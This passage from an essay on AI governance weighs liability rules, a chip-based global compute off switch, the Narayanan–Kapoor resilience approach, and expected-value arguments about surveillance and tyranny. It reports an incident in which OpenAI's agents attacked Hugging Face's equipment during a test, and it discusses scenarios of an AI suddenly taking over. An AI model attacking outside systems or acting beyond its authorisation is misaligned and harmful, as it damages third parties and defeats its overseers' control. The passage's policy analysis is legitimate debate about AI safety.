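Buterin's first answer is legal liability, which applies to whatever harm occurs and doesn't require legislators to guess how people will build AI. He would put it mainly on users, but also on the companies that offer or develop AI. More unusually, he suggests that if an AI hijacks equipment and a catastrophe follows, the equipment's owners should share the liability. That would be hard on a company like Hugging Face, which was the victim in July, but it would give every company a strong reason to secure its computers.

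If liability weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. One design would put a trusted component in industrial AI chips, but not in consumer devices. The chips would run only if three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. The signatures would cover all the chips, so the bodies couldn't shut down only a rival's data centre.

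So even a leading advocate of decentralisation would accept a worldwide off switch in an emergency. That power is much narrower than a camera around every neck, because it stops machines without watching people. But each of the three bodies could halt the entire AI industry by refusing to sign, which would give it a lot of leverage, and a government could bribe or threaten the body's officials.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

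Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who distrust estimates of extinction risk, reject central control more firmly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will be as important as earlier general-purpose technologies but will spread through society slowly enough for people to keep control of it. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, and to reject nonproliferation measures such as licences or bans on models that anyone can download.

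They argue that nonproliferation won't work for long. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training is getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. Nonproliferation would also leave everyone relying on the same few models, so a flaw in one would expose every business that uses it. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows.

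Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where an attack lands. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. If the developer makes the model refuse, honest users don't get their email, and the fraudster can find another model. An email filter catches the message whoever wrote it. Governments can likewise make it harder to buy dangerous biological materials, which protects people whether or not a terrorist used AI.

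The Knight First Amendment Institute's sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explains which policies need special justification. It considers a policy more extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The paper gives the example of encryption software, which the American government tried to restrict because criminals might use it. The government eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The paper also asks anyone who favours strong controls where they would stop, and whether they would forbid open models, require approval for every release, or limit where AI researchers may travel.

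These are good tests, and SB 53 does well on them. The legislature passed it in the ordinary way, and it forbids no model. MIRI's treaty does badly on the first, though countries could ratify it democratically. The test about responsibility works much better for misuse than for loss of control. If someone uses a chatbot to commit fraud, that person is to blame. But nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so the company that built and ran them is the obvious one to restrain.

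Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have neglected resilience. Resilience requires new funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with an order. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. A safety advocate could fairly answer that this improvement may take decades.

### When there is no time to adapt

Resilience and defensive technology both take time to build, and some dangers might not leave enough. Bostrom imagines a scientist publishing a result and a blogger explaining a week later how anybody could use it for mass murder. A government might then have only hours or days to act. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that his worst case for AI is a sudden leap, such as an algorithm that lets its discoverer find all the other improvements before anyone else and then take over everything.

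Narayanan and Kapoor think such a leap is unlikely. They expect that an AI would have to prove itself in lower-stakes work before anyone trusted it with important decisions, and that a dangerous system would fail these trials. OpenAI's agents did misbehave in a test, as this view predicts, but trials are a safeguard only if developers can contain the systems they are testing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also sort their proposals by what would happen if they were wrong about AI being a normal technology. Early warning systems, whistleblower protections and research on AI risks would help in either case. Encouraging open models would make society more resilient if they are right, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course may be impossible, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have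 downloaded it. Safety advocates argue for a pause because some choices are irreversible, and that argument has some force here too.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation can keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for a few months at most. For someone worried about ordinary crime, that delay may not be worth a licensing system. But they accept that short-term limits on access may help, because defenders can use the time to fix their systems. If a new model can find thousands of flaws in hospital software, six months' notice is very valuable. Restricting access and strengthening defenses work best together, because the delay helps only if defenders use it to prepare.

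### Counting the danger of control

Expected-value reasoners can take concentrated power into account without a new principle. A dictatorship that never ended would be an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently destroy most of humanity's prospects.

An expected-value calculation can easily favor rejecting universal surveillance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, and that universal surveillance would then prevent the disaster four times out of five. Suppose it also has a 5% chance of producing a permanent tyranny, whether or not the world is vulnerable. Surveillance then removes an 8% chance of disaster and adds a 5% chance of tyranny. Humanity could recover from a disaster that killed 15% of people but not from a permanent tyranny, so anyone who gives special weight to irreversible losses should probably reject surveillance. The answer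 could be the opposite if the disaster were extinction.

These probabilities are invented, but many people in AI safety seem not to have used any. Toner says the community has long discussed the danger of a stable totalitarian state, but until recently seldom treated it as a reason to doubt centralised solutions. Bostrom argues that a careful surveillance project, begun in calm times, might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would start in a crisis. He also suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Both ideas are possible, but he concedes that even an idle system makes oppression more likely, because whoever takes power later can switch it on.

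Monitoring large data centres is much less dangerous than monitoring people, since inspectors would visit a limited number of buildings and have no reason to listen to anyone's conversations. The danger grows as training becomes cheaper and inspectors have to look in more places. An advocate of a long pause therefore has to estimate the risk of abuse both in its first year and in its twentieth, when inspectors might be looking for a supercomputer that fits in a basement.

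Critics of regulation often leave out part of the calculation too. If governments do nothing, a single company could build a superintelligence and gain more power than any regulator has ever had. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, discusses this problem, including who could be trusted with such a system even if it obeyed its owners. The problem applies equally to accelerationists and to safety advocates who want one careful project to build superintelligence first.
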